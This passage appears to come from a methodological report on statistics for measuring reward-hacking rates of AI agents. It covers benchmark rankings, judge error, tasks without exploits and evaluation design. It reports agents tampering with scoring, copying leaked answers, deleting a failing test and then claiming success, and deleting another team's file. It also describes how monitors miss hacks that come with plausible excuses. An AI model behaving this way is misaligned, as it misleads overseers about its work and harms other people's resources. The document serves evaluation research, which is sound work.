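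The published family rates can't be simple shares of the runs described, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Ten instances of six steps give 60 observations per family, so the lowest possible rate above zero is 1.7%, yet the published rates include values such as 0.3% and 0.5%. The rates are also more regular across models than chance would typically produce. For each of the four OpenAI reasoning models, the odds of a hack were between 1.97 and 2.09 times as high when speeding up programs as when processing data. With 60 observations per family, chance alone should typically move such a ratio up or down by a factor of about two (own calculations). An analyst should therefore wait for the planned release of the logs before using the family rates to estimate an interaction between models and kinds of task.

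### Harder variants and the choice of scale

The previous discussion of difficulty noted that none of the 13 models hacked less on the benchmark's harder variants. Whether some models are more *sensitive* to difficulty than others is a question about interaction, and the answer depends on the scale:

| Model | Standard | Hard | Increase | Odds ratio (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 points | not defined |
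| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.8 points | not defined |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.3 points | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 4.3 points | 2.2 |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 7.8 points | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 8.4 points | 1.8 |

Difficulty affected the models with high rates the most when measured in percentage points, but the models with low rates the most when measured in odds. A claim that a model is "more sensitive to difficulty" therefore needs to specify the scale. The odds ratio for DeepSeek-V3 is very uncertain, since a rate of 0.6% corresponds to only about two hacks.

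The main lesson for developers is that a hacking rate near zero on standard tasks doesn't show that a model will rarely hack on harder ones. Zero hacks in 275 observations is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%, and rates were higher on the hard variants. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Apart from models that were tied on the standard variants, only DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched places, and their rates were too close to separate in either condition.

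The number of steps in a task can also distort comparisons. When the benchmark links steps into a chain, it counts the whole chain as one observation. The average hack rate was low for chains of one or two steps but rose sharply to 8.1% at five. Longer chains offer more opportunities to hack, so some increase would occur even if the agent were no more likely to hack each step. A rate of 1.7% per step would produce 8.1% over five independent steps (own calculation). This doesn't explain the suddenness of the rise, which Thaman attributes to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Either way, giving one model longer chains than another could by itself create a difference in their hack rates.

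### Hardened environments

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also ran the models in an environment with fewer weaknesses. Among other changes, it removed the grader's files from the agent's reach, protected the files that affect scoring, randomized intermediate outputs and verified each step. Together, the changes reduced the average hack rate by 87.7%, from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Restricting file access on its own reduced hacking by 36.9%, and protecting the evaluation with stricter checks reduced it by 41.5%.

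This is a strong result because the same models attempted the same kinds of task in both environments. However, the published interval for the reduction, 4.8 to 6.6 points, is too narrow to apply to other tasks. It matches what 3,575 independent observations in each environment would give (13 models times 275, own calculation), but the observations come from four families and every model met the same weaknesses, so they are not independent. The baseline of 6.5% is also higher than the plain average of the 13 rates in the ranking, which is 4.6% (own calculation), so it must come from a different mix of runs or a different weighting of them.

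Hardening may change how models rank even if it reduces hacking on average. Among the models with low hacking rates, those that hacked at all mostly used leaked information, such as the answer file in the log task. The OpenAI reasoning models more often skipped required steps, and several of them tampered with the scoring. Removing the leaked files would probably reduce hacking more in the first group than in the second. A ranking from one environment may therefore partly reflect which weaknesses the evaluator happened to leave open.

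### Which gaps in Gray Swan's ranking are clear?

Gray Swan's tracker, public since December 2026, ranks 20 current models on the same 25 scenarios. Its definition of cheating includes causing damage on the way to a goal. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

The number of runs behind each score is unclear. Faisal reports five repetitions of each variant. If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Gray Swan's own figures of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon fit this, but 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen do not. Running every scenario 10, 15 or 20 times can't produce all four scores either (own calculation), so some scenarios probably have more variants than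 others.

The more important number for a claim about similar scenarios is 25. For two models, a 95% confidence interval for the average paired difference extends 2.06 × SD/5 to each side, where SD is the standard deviation of the differences across scenarios. A gap is therefore clear only if the SD is less than about 2.4 times the gap:

| Models compared | Scores | Gap | SD must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
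| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8%, 1.1% | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1%, 8.0% | 3.9 points | 9 points |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0%, 18.6% | 10.6 points | 26 points |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9%, 62.8% | 11.9 points | 29 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8%, 62.8% | 62.0 points | 150 points |

(Gaps and limits are own calculations. Scores for Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from Faisal.)

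We can learn almost nothing from the gap between the two GPT-6.2 models, because it would disappear if Sol's rate on a single scenario were 7.5 points lower. By contrast, the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clear whatever the scenario results are, because the standard deviation can't be much above 50 points.

The intermediate cases depend on per-scenario results, which the averages don't show. For Claude Opus 5.5, Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which implies that its hack rate has an SD of about 8 points across scenarios (own calculation, if the interval accounts for differences between scenarios). If Gemini 4 Neon's hack rate varied just as much but was uncorrelated with Opus's, the per-scenario differences between the models would have an SD of about 12 points, too high for a gap of 3.9 points to be clear. If the two models tended to hack the same scenarios, the gap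 could be clear.

The 11.9-point gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last two models in the ranking, could come from three scenarios that Gemini always hacks and Grok never does, with identical rates on the other 22. The SD of the per-scenario differences would then be 33 points, and the interval for the gap would include zero. More generally, if a gap comes from equal increases in a few scenarios, its interval excludes zero only when at least four of the 25 are involved (own calculations).

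These thresholds are somewhat generous. If results within each of the 11 environments are closely related, the SD across environments has to be below 1.5 times the gap rather than 2.4 times. A ranking of 20 models also contains 190 pairs, so if all 20 were equally prone to hacking, about 9 or 10 pairs would still pass a 5% test by chance (own calculations). According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data by model and environment, so readers can calculate the paired differences instead of guessing from the averages.

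### 134 submissions on the same 49 tasks

Adding more models can make a result look far more certain than it is. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to three rounds of deliberately incorrect solutions, and Rajan ran the benchmark's tests on them. On 14 tasks, at least one incorrect solution passed, and Rajan calls these tasks hackable. The other 35 count as robust.

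Rajan then took public results from 134 submissions that had all attempted the same 49 tasks. Within groups of tasks that developers had rated as similarly difficult, 123 of the 134 submissions had a higher pass rate on hackable tasks. A random-effects meta-analysis gave an average difference of 14.14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.80 to 16.48 and an *I*² of 0%.

The interval implies a standard error of 1.2 points, which is wrong because it assumes the submissions' errors are independent, when all submissions face the same tasks. If one of the 14 hackable tasks is easy for reasons unrelated to its tests, it can raise the pass rate on hackable tasks by up to 7.1 points in every submission, so averaging over more submissions doesn't remove this error.

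To see how much it matters, write the observed difference for submission *m* as

*Δₘ* = *δ* + *B* + *eₘ*

Here *δ* is the true average difference, *B* is the shared error from this particular choice of tasks, and *eₘ* is the error specific to the submission. Let *s*² be the total error variance for one submission and *ρ* the share of it that comes from *B*. With equal weights, the squared standard error of the average is *s*²(1 + 133*ρ*)/134. The published interval implies that *s* is about 13.8 points, so the result depends on *ρ* as follows (own calculations):

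| Share of error in common (*ρ*) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 points | 11.8 to 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.5 points | 5 to 23 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 points | −5 to 33 |
| 1 | 13.8 points | −13 to 41 |

The interval includes zero once *ρ* exceeds about 0.27. At *ρ* = 1, the 134 submissions are worth no more than one.

Shared tasks push *I*² toward zero, so the value of 0% doesn't show that all submissions have the same effect and doesn't support the narrow interval. *I*² compares the spread of the 134 differences with the spread that their estimated errors should produce. Those error estimates include the chance of drawing unusual tasks, but unusual tasks move all the submissions together and so add nothing to the spread. If the true effects were all equal, Cochran's *Q* would average 133 × (1 − *ρ*) instead of 133, and the formula sets *I*² to zero whenever *Q* is below 133. With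 *ρ* at 0.5, the true effects could have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points before *I*² would be expected to rise above zero (own calculation). The 0% therefore can't support Rajan's conclusion that the effect doesn't depend on which models the analysis includes.

The published results give some indication of the size of *ρ*. If the differences are normally distributed around 14.14 and 92% of them are positive, their standard deviation is about 10 points. That is well below the 13.8 points expected from independent errors, which implies a *ρ* of at least 0.46. The standard error would then be at least 9.4 points, and the interval would run from about −4 to 33 (own calculations). This estimate is rough because the differences may not be normal and the submissions vary in precision. The sign test has the same weakness as the meta-analysis, because the 123 positive results are not independent.

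A better analysis would fit the crossed-effects model to all the individual results, with a term for whether a task is hackable. The standard error of that term would reflect the number of tasks in each group, 14 and 35. If average pass rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, that standard error can't fall below about 9.5 points, however many submissions there are (own calculation).

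All 14 hackable tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Astropy and Django. If problems from these projects are easier for some other reason, that would look like an effect of weak tests. The gap was 25.64 points before Rajan accounted for difficulty, and adjusting for a coarse human rating removed almost half of it. A more precise measure of difficulty might remove more.

Pass rates don't measure how often models hack, because a submission can pass a weak test with a correct solution, an honest mistake that the test misses, or a deliberate exploit. Rajan's analysis doesn't separate these cases. Weak tests accept more honest mistakes, so they would raise pass rates even if no model tried to cheat. The audit shows directly that incorrect solutions can pass on 14 of the 49 tasks, but it is unknown how often the 134 submissions passed this way.

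### When more tasks do not settle a ranking

If 49 tasks are too few, adding more may help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* examines when it does, using nearly 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and results from a second collection. It measures task success rather than hacking, but its method applies to any yes-or-no label.

The paper adds another source of variation, the *scaffold*, which is the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and turns its output into actions. Some models work better with one scaffold than with another, just as some hack one task more than another. If every model uses the same scaffold, any benefit it gives them all equally cancels from a comparison, but an interaction between model and scaffold still affects the result.

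The method comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and other tests. It divides the variation in results into components and calculates a reliability between 0 and 1, the share of the variation in the models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. With *k* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability is

*V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*k* + *V*(model × scaffold)/*s* + *V*(rest)/(*ks*)]

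Adding tasks reduces only the terms with *k* in the denominator. Suppose the four variances, in the order of the formula, are 1, 1, 0.5 and 3.29. The last value, π²/3, is the standard variance of chance in a single yes-or-no result on the log-odds scale. The reliability then depends on the design (invented variances, own calculations):

| Design | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 1 scaffold | 10 | 0.52 |
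| 100 tasks, 1 scaffold | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 100 | 0.77 |

Running half as many tasks with two scaffolds is better than running unlimited tasks with one.

The leaderboard data show the same pattern. The reliability of rankings of underlying models ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across benchmarks. With the existing scaffolds, adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would have raised it by at most 0.097. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. Someone choosing a complete system gets the model and scaffold together, so the fit between them counts as a real difference between systems rather than as error.

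On GAIA, 13 of 21 models ran with both scaffolds, but on one coding benchmark only 2 of 24 did (own calculations from the numbers of models and combinations). The data from the coding benchmark therefore contain very little information about whether a high score comes from the model or its scaffold. Bayesian priors still make an estimate possible, but according to the paper they can't replace the missing comparisons.

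Spreading tasks over more benchmarks can also make a ranking more reliable. For a ranking meant to hold across many kinds of work, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* projects a reliability of 0.44 when all tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 when the same number come from nine. Extra tasks from one benchmark reveal more about performance on that benchmark, including strengths that don't carry over to other work. The projection assumes that each benchmark is about equally informative, so adding a poor benchmark could help less than adding tasks to a sound one.

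Reward hacking comparisons have similar limits. *EvilGenie* tested each company's model mainly through that company's own software, such as Codex or Claude Code, so its results rank combinations of model and software rather than models alone. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* used the same scaffold for every model, which makes its comparison fairer, but the ranking might differ with another scaffold. The prompt can also change the ranking. In *BAITBENCH*, GPT-5.4 hacked more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro under the ordinary prompt but less often under the one that stressed validity. Running more tasks under only one of these prompts would have measured that prompt's ranking more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown that the other prompt reverses it.

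## Labeling errors and tasks that cannot be hacked

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every label is correct and that an observed hack rate differs from the true rate only by chance. But judges miss some hacks and flag some honest runs, and when these errors vary by task, they look like differences in the model's behavior. A rate of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have declined an exploit or the task may not have had one.

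### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of hacked runs that it labels as hacked. Its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of honest runs that it labels as honest. If the true hack rate is *θ*, the expected observed rate is

*p* = Se × *θ* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *θ*)

Suppose the true hacking rate is 0.7%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. Of 100,000 runs, 700 are hacks, and the judge catches 560 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 99,300 honest runs, or 1,986. The observed rate is therefore 2,546 flagged runs, or 2.5%, which is more than three times the true rate. Of the flagged runs, 78% are honest (own calculation).

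Real judges have similar error rates. Gabor and colleagues cite a GPT-5 monitor that METR used, which flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. METR found that GPT-5 had hacked in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. At that true rate, the monitor alone would have flagged about 6.4% of runs (own calculation, assuming its error rates applied to all 789 runs).

Reviewing every flagged run by hand removes most false alarms but doesn't find hacks that were never flagged. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* used this kind of review to get a rate of 0.7% for o3 on HCAST, so that rate is probably too low. If the sensitivity were 80%, the true rate would be 0.9% (own calculation). METR warns that it may have missed a significant number of hacks, since its monitor and its search for unusually high scores each missed some that the other found.

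### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the equation for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language-model judges:

*θ* = (*p* + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0255 − 0.02)/0.78, or 0.7%. The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

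The correction works here because the error rates are known exactly. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from runs that people have labeled, and small mistakes can ruin the result when hacks are rare (own calculations, for the same observed rate):

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 98% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 97% | −0.6% |
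| 80% | 99% | 2.0% |

A ten-point error in sensitivity barely changes the corrected rate, but a one-point error in specificity makes it negative or nearly triples it. With 200 labeled honest runs, specificity has a standard error of 1.0 point, which alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of 1.3 points. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to half the true rate would take about 2,600 such runs (own calculations).

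The correction sometimes produces negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalog. For one catalog, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Replacing negative rates with zero would hide the problem and bias the average upward.

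A confidence interval must therefore include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this by repeating the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers under review and redrawing the judge's sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator of hack rates could resample tasks in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also shows how to divide the labeling effort to narrow the interval. In the example above, the best division is about 50 honest runs for every hack (own calculation).

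Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows in proportion to 1/*J*². PPI++, an alternative, starts from the rate in the human-labeled runs and adjusts it using the judge's labels on the remaining runs. It avoids dividing by *J*, and its intervals stayed close to 95% coverage in Fiedler's simulations. It still needs enough human-labeled runs to include some hacks, and at a true rate of 0.7%, 200 random runs would contain only one or two.

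### When judge error varies between tasks

Zhong and colleagues measured how much a judge's sensitivity can depend on the task. Every run that passed their contradictory tests was a hack, so they could count the hacks a judge missed. With the same prompt, language-model judges caught 86% to 89% of hacks on short programming problems but only 42% to 65% on problems from real software projects.

Suppose a model hacks 30% of its runs on both kinds of problem, and the judge catches 88% of hacks on one kind and 50% on the other. With no false alarms, the observed rates are 26% and 15%, a gap of 0.71 on the log-odds scale with no difference in behavior (own calculation). When hacks are rare and there are no false alarms, the observed log-odds for task *i* are approximately the true log-odds plus ln(Se*ᵢ*). The between-task variance then becomes

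*τ*² + variance of ln(Se*ᵢ*) + 2 × covariance of the true log-odds and ln(Se*ᵢ*)

The covariance can be negative, and judge error may then make variation look smaller. GPT-5 hacked 76% of the software problems in one version of Zhong and colleagues' benchmark and 2.9% of the short problems, a gap of 4.7 in log-odds. A judge with a sensitivity of 50% on the software problems and 88% on the short ones would have reported 38% and 2.6%, a gap of 3.2 (own calculation).

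False alarms also distort *τ*. If the specificity is 98% on every task, no expected rate can fall below 2%, provided the judge flags at least 2% of real hacks. Tasks with true rates of 0.1% and 1% are 2.3 apart in log-odds, but with a sensitivity of 80% their observed rates would be 2.1% and 2.8%, only 0.3 apart. If the specificity instead varied from 90% to 99% across tasks, a model that never hacked would appear to have rates from 1% to 10% (own calculations). More runs would not remove these false differences and would make them look more certain.

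Judge error can also vary between the models being compared. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a language-model judge set to flag 5% of honest runs caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it could not. If two models each hacked 20% of their runs but only one developer disclosed its model's reasoning, the judge would flag 20.4% of that model's runs and 12.8% of the other's (own calculation).

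Correcting both models with the same error rates can make such a comparison worse. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, one judge's *J* was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's, and the shared correction produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better.

### Estimating judge error and hack rates together

A better approach is to label a subsample for each kind of task and add the judge's errors to the binomial mixed model. The true hack rates *pᵢ* are distributed as before, but the counts are now of flagged runs. For task *i* of kind *g*:

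- flagged runs ~ Binomial(*nᵢ*, Se*g* × *pᵢ* + (1 − Sp*g*) × (1 − *pᵢ*))
- flagged runs among the labeled hacks ~ Binomial(number of labeled hacks, Se*g*)
- flagged runs among the labeled honest runs ~ Binomial(number of labeled honest runs, 1 − Sp*g*)

The software estimates all the quantities together and keeps the true rate from going below zero, so a small labeled subsample leads to a wide interval instead of an impossible value. Without labels, the data can't separate how often the model hacks from how often the judge catches it. An observed rate of 15% could mean that the model hacks 15% of its runs and the judge catches every hack, or that the model hacks 30% and the judge misses half.

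The subsample should include runs from many tasks. A judge that doesn't recognize an exploit may miss it in all 20 runs of a task, so labeling those runs gives little information about its sensitivity on other tasks. If sensitivity still varies among tasks of the same kind, the model needs a separate term for that variation, or *τ* will include it.

Evaluators cannot estimate the judge's sensitivity by checking only flagged runs, because the hacks it misses are among the unflagged ones. These are hard to find, since only about 1 in 700 unflagged runs is a hack in the 0.7% example. If evaluators check 50 unflagged runs and find no hacks, up to 7% of unflagged runs could still be hacks, which is ten times the true hack rate (own calculation, Wilson interval). Evaluators can sample flagged runs more heavily to find more hacks, but the analysis must then weight each label by the inverse of the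 run's probability of being chosen.

### Ways of labeling runs

Language-model judges are the cheapest way to label runs that require reading, but their accuracy varies widely. Gabor and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 308 submissions with 12 known hacks. It missed two hacks, both on a problem with an incorrect test that the judge could not see. Two misses in 12 are compatible with a sensitivity from 55% to 95% (own calculation). The researchers also assumed that most unflagged submissions were honest, so if every method missed a hack, they would overestimate the judge's sensitivity.

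A language model judge did much worse in *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026). Given only the task, the transcript and the result for 40 runs, it missed 65% of hacks and flagged 62.5% of honest runs. Its *J* was −0.28 (own calculation), which is worse than guessing. The human annotators could also see records of how the grader had computed the score, which may explain some of the disagreement between them and the model.

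Judges often miss hacks that have an innocent explanation. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, an agent justified matching a wrong test as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted that justification. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that judges tended to dismiss degenerate solutions as poor engineering, even when given a more specific prompt.

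Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* had a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.94 on one task family and 0.52 on another. Judges that agree can still both be wrong. In a human check of difficult runs, the human disagreed with both judges on five of the 23 usable cases where the judges agreed.

Human review is the usual standard, but it is slow and reviewers may need to know the task well. The judge's verdict can also influence reviewers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form displayed that verdict, which biases the human label toward it and makes the judge look more accurate. Reviewers should label runs before they see the judge's verdict.

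When exploits are planted, a program can label the hacks. Roth and colleagues describe their detector for command-line tasks as "sound but not complete" because every flag corresponds to real access to a forbidden file, but the detector can't detect any other exploit. The measured rates are therefore lower bounds on the overall rate of hacking.

Hidden tests are another automatic check, but they also flag honest mistakes. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, three were partial heuristic solutions, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed a special case.

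### Tasks without an exploit

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between a task that exposes an exploit and a run that uses it. In one of their tasks, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent solved it from the records, while another found the hidden answers online and copied them. Both got full marks. The honest run is evidence about whether the agent would use an exploit, because one was available. An honest run on a task with no exploit provides little such evidence.

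Tasks without exploits lower the pooled hacking rate. If tasks A and B in the invented data had no exploit, the rate would be 43.8% (35 of 80 runs) on the remaining tasks, compared with 29.2% (35 of 120) on all tasks.

These tasks also add variation that has nothing to do with the model. Let *π* be the share of tasks with an exploit, and let *m* and *V* be the mean and variance of the hack rate on those tasks. Across all tasks, the mean is *πm* and the variance is

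*πV* + *π*(1 − *π*)*m*²

If the model hacks every exploitable task 40% of the time and half the tasks have no exploit, the mean hacking rate across all tasks is 20% and the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, although *V* is zero. On the log-odds scale, *τ* has no stable value, because the log-odds of a zero rate is minus infinity. A binomial mixed model fitted to these data would give a *τ* of roughly 2.7 with 20 runs per task and 4.9 with 200 (own calculation).

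The simplest approach is to exclude tasks that have no exploit, identifying them with evidence that doesn't depend on the results under study. For example, an evaluator could inspect the scorer or instruct another agent to cheat. Dropping every task with no observed hacks would also remove tasks the model could have hacked but didn't, and so would overstate its hacking rate on hackable tasks.

However, failing to find an exploit doesn't prove that none exists. Zheng and colleagues' automated scan of the task files found 77% to 100% of the known exploit chains, depending on the benchmark. In one case it missed, the agent reached a protected folder through the software that ran the test environment, which was not in the task files.

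Evaluators who want to keep all the tasks can separately report the share with a known exploit and the hack rate on those tasks. In Roth and colleagues' command-line benchmark, every task has a planted exploit, so that share is 100%. The hack rate should include every run on the tasks with a known exploit, because counting only runs in which the agent *noticed* an exploit would ignore differences in how hard models look for one.

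When nobody knows which tasks have exploits, a zero-inflated model can estimate their share. It gives each task a probability *π* of having an exploit and sets the hack rate to exactly zero otherwise. The chance of no hacks in *n* runs is then

(1 − *π*) + *π* × average of (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

where the average covers the tasks with an exploit. How well the model can tell the two kinds of task apart depends on how often the AI model uses exploits that exist. If half the tasks have one, a clean result in 20 runs implies the following (own calculations):

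| Hack rate on every task with an exploit | Chance that a clean task has no exploit |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 20% | 99% |

If an AI model rarely hacks, its own runs can't show whether a task with no observed hacks can be hacked. Results from other models help, because one confirmed hack by any of them proves that the task has an exploit.

The zero-inflated model must also account for judge error. If the judge's specificity is 98%, a task that cannot be hacked has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 runs (own calculation). Without a term for false alarms, the model would classify every task with a false alarm as exploitable.

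### Failed attempts and disputed cases

A task without an exploit must have a hack rate of zero if only successful hacks count. If attempts also count, the rate can be high, and neither excluding the task nor using a zero-inflated model is appropriate. METR counted attempts in one task, where o3 often wrote code to read the answers to programming problems, although the answers were not there. METR considered this reward hacking because the model had probably learned the behavior in training.

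Counting only successful hacks can lower published rates considerably. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that about 30% of solutions to GSO, a benchmark on making software faster, were hacks, but only 18% were hacks that passed the correctness tests. In *EvilGenie*, two of Claude Code's three hacks on the unambiguous problems failed the visible tests, so counting only hacks that passed would reduce its rate from 2.1% to 0.7% (own calculation).

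Attempted hacks are the better measure of a model's tendency to hack, while successful hacks show how much cheating has inflated its scores. The success rate also depends on skill, so it can rise as a model becomes more capable even if the model attempts no more hacks.

Some cases remain disputed after careful review. METR excluded a task that restricted which programming operations the model could use, because it was unclear whether models broke the rule to score higher or forgot it. The heuristic solutions in *EvilGenie* pose a similar problem.

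A statistical correction can't settle such cases, because sensitivity and specificity are undefined until the evaluator decides what counts as a hack. Evaluators can instead give disputed runs their own label and calculate the hacking rate and *τ* with and without them. If disputed runs occur mainly on a few kinds of task, the definition of a hack may affect *τ* more than the judge's mistakes do.

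## Designing and reporting an evaluation

With most budgets, an evaluator must choose between adding tasks and running the same tasks more often. Adding tasks usually gives a better estimate of the average hack rate on new tasks, but the evaluator still needs some repeated runs to learn how much the hack rate differs between tasks.

### More tasks or more runs

The trade-off follows from the variance formula behind the design effect. For *K* tasks drawn at random, with *n* runs of each,

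variance of the average rate = *V*/*K* + *W*/(*Kn*)

where *V* is the variance of the true hack rates across tasks and *W* is the average variance of a single run within a task. Extra tasks shrink both terms, while extra runs shrink only the second.

In the invented data, the six observed rates have a variance of 0.172. The average of *x*(*n* − *x*)/(*n*(*n* − 1)), where *x* is the number of hacked runs on a task, gives a *W* of 0.066. Subtracting *W*/20 from 0.172 leaves a *V* of 0.169. If these values held for a larger suite, the standard errors would be as follows (own calculation):

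| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 17.0 points |
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 16.9 points |
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 12.0 points |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 5.8 points |
| 120 | 1 | 120 | 4.4 points |

Doubling the runs on the same six tasks barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 120 runs over 120 tasks cuts it by about three quarters.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same trade-off for success on programming problems. They ran 16 AI models five times on each of 99 problems, under two prompts. On average, a model either always passed or always failed about 80% of the problems, so repetition could remove little noise. Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The corresponding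 figure for the invented data is 15% (own calculation).

New tasks cost money to write and check, however. Let *c* be the cost of one new task, measured in runs. A budget of *B* runs then pays for *B*/(*c* + *n*) tasks, and the variance of the average is (*V* + *W*/*n*)(*c* + *n*)/*B*. The value of *n* that minimizes it is

*n* = √(*Wc*/*V*)

With the invented data and tasks that cost as much as 100 runs, the best *n* is about 6. A budget worth 10,000 runs would give these results (own calculation):

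| Runs per task | Affordable tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.9 points |
| 6 | 94 | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 83 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5.8 points |

Any number of runs per task from a few to 20 is nearly as good as the best number, so the evaluator doesn't need to know *c* precisely. But 20 would be the best number only if a task cost about 1,000 times as much as a run.

The variance formula also assumes that results on different tasks are independent, which can fail if the evaluator does all the runs in one batch. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a 95-task test of tool use 23 times with the same configuration. Success rates ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Independent results with the same average could have a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points (own calculation). The excess could be due to chance or to a condition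 that affected many tasks at once, such as a slow server. Evaluators can detect such effects by spreading the runs over several days.

### What one run per task leaves out

One run per task is enough to estimate the average rate for similar tasks and its standard error. But data from single runs can't separate *V* from *W*, so they can't be used to estimate *τ*, a prediction interval or the standard error for a fixed suite, and they provide almost no information about any single task.

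*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) covers 22 AI models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts. Its total of 1,518 runs matches one run for each combination (own calculation). An instruction with explicit consequences reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, and this average is informative because it covers all the models and tasks. Kouremetis also reports that prompts increased cheating in four models. With 23 runs per model under each prompt, one additional hacked run raises a model's rate by 4.3 points, so repeated runs are needed to tell whether small increases are real.

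Running each task two or three times can give nearly as good an estimate of the intraclass correlation as running it five times. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, a pilot of two or three runs on half of the problems predicted the intraclass correlation on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. With all five runs, the error was 0.08.

An evaluator with 120 runs could therefore run 60 tasks twice, or run 100 tasks once and repeat a random 20 of them. The second design lowers the standard error from 5.8 to 4.8 points. But in the invented population, only two or three of the 20 repeated tasks would give different labels in their two runs, compared with about eight of the 60 (own calculations), so running 60 tasks twice is better for estimating *τ*.

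### Choosing the tasks

The choice of tasks depends on the claim the hack rate is meant to support. A developer looking for exploits should choose tasks likely to elicit hacking. To support a claim about everyday use, the tasks should come from records of that use, including routine tasks where nobody expects a hack.

Reward hacking rates may be much lower in everyday use than on tasks with planted shortcuts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the set. Misrepresenting success overlaps with reward hacking but isn't identical to it, so the 2% is only a rough guide to the hack rate in everyday use.

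*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes evaluations that reduce a behavioral tendency to one score, because the score depends on the benchmark's mix of situations. The paper instead rates what each task demands and estimates the model's tendency relative to those demands. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. The paper tested four tendencies, including risk aversion and a bias between red and blue, but did not test reward hacking. For hack rates, a simpler remedy is to group the tasks and weight each group by its expected use.

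### Reweighting to expected use

Let *q* be a group's expected share of use and *r* its average hack rate in the suite. Then

- reweighted rate = sum of *q* × *r*
- squared standard error = sum of *q*² × (standard error of *r*)²

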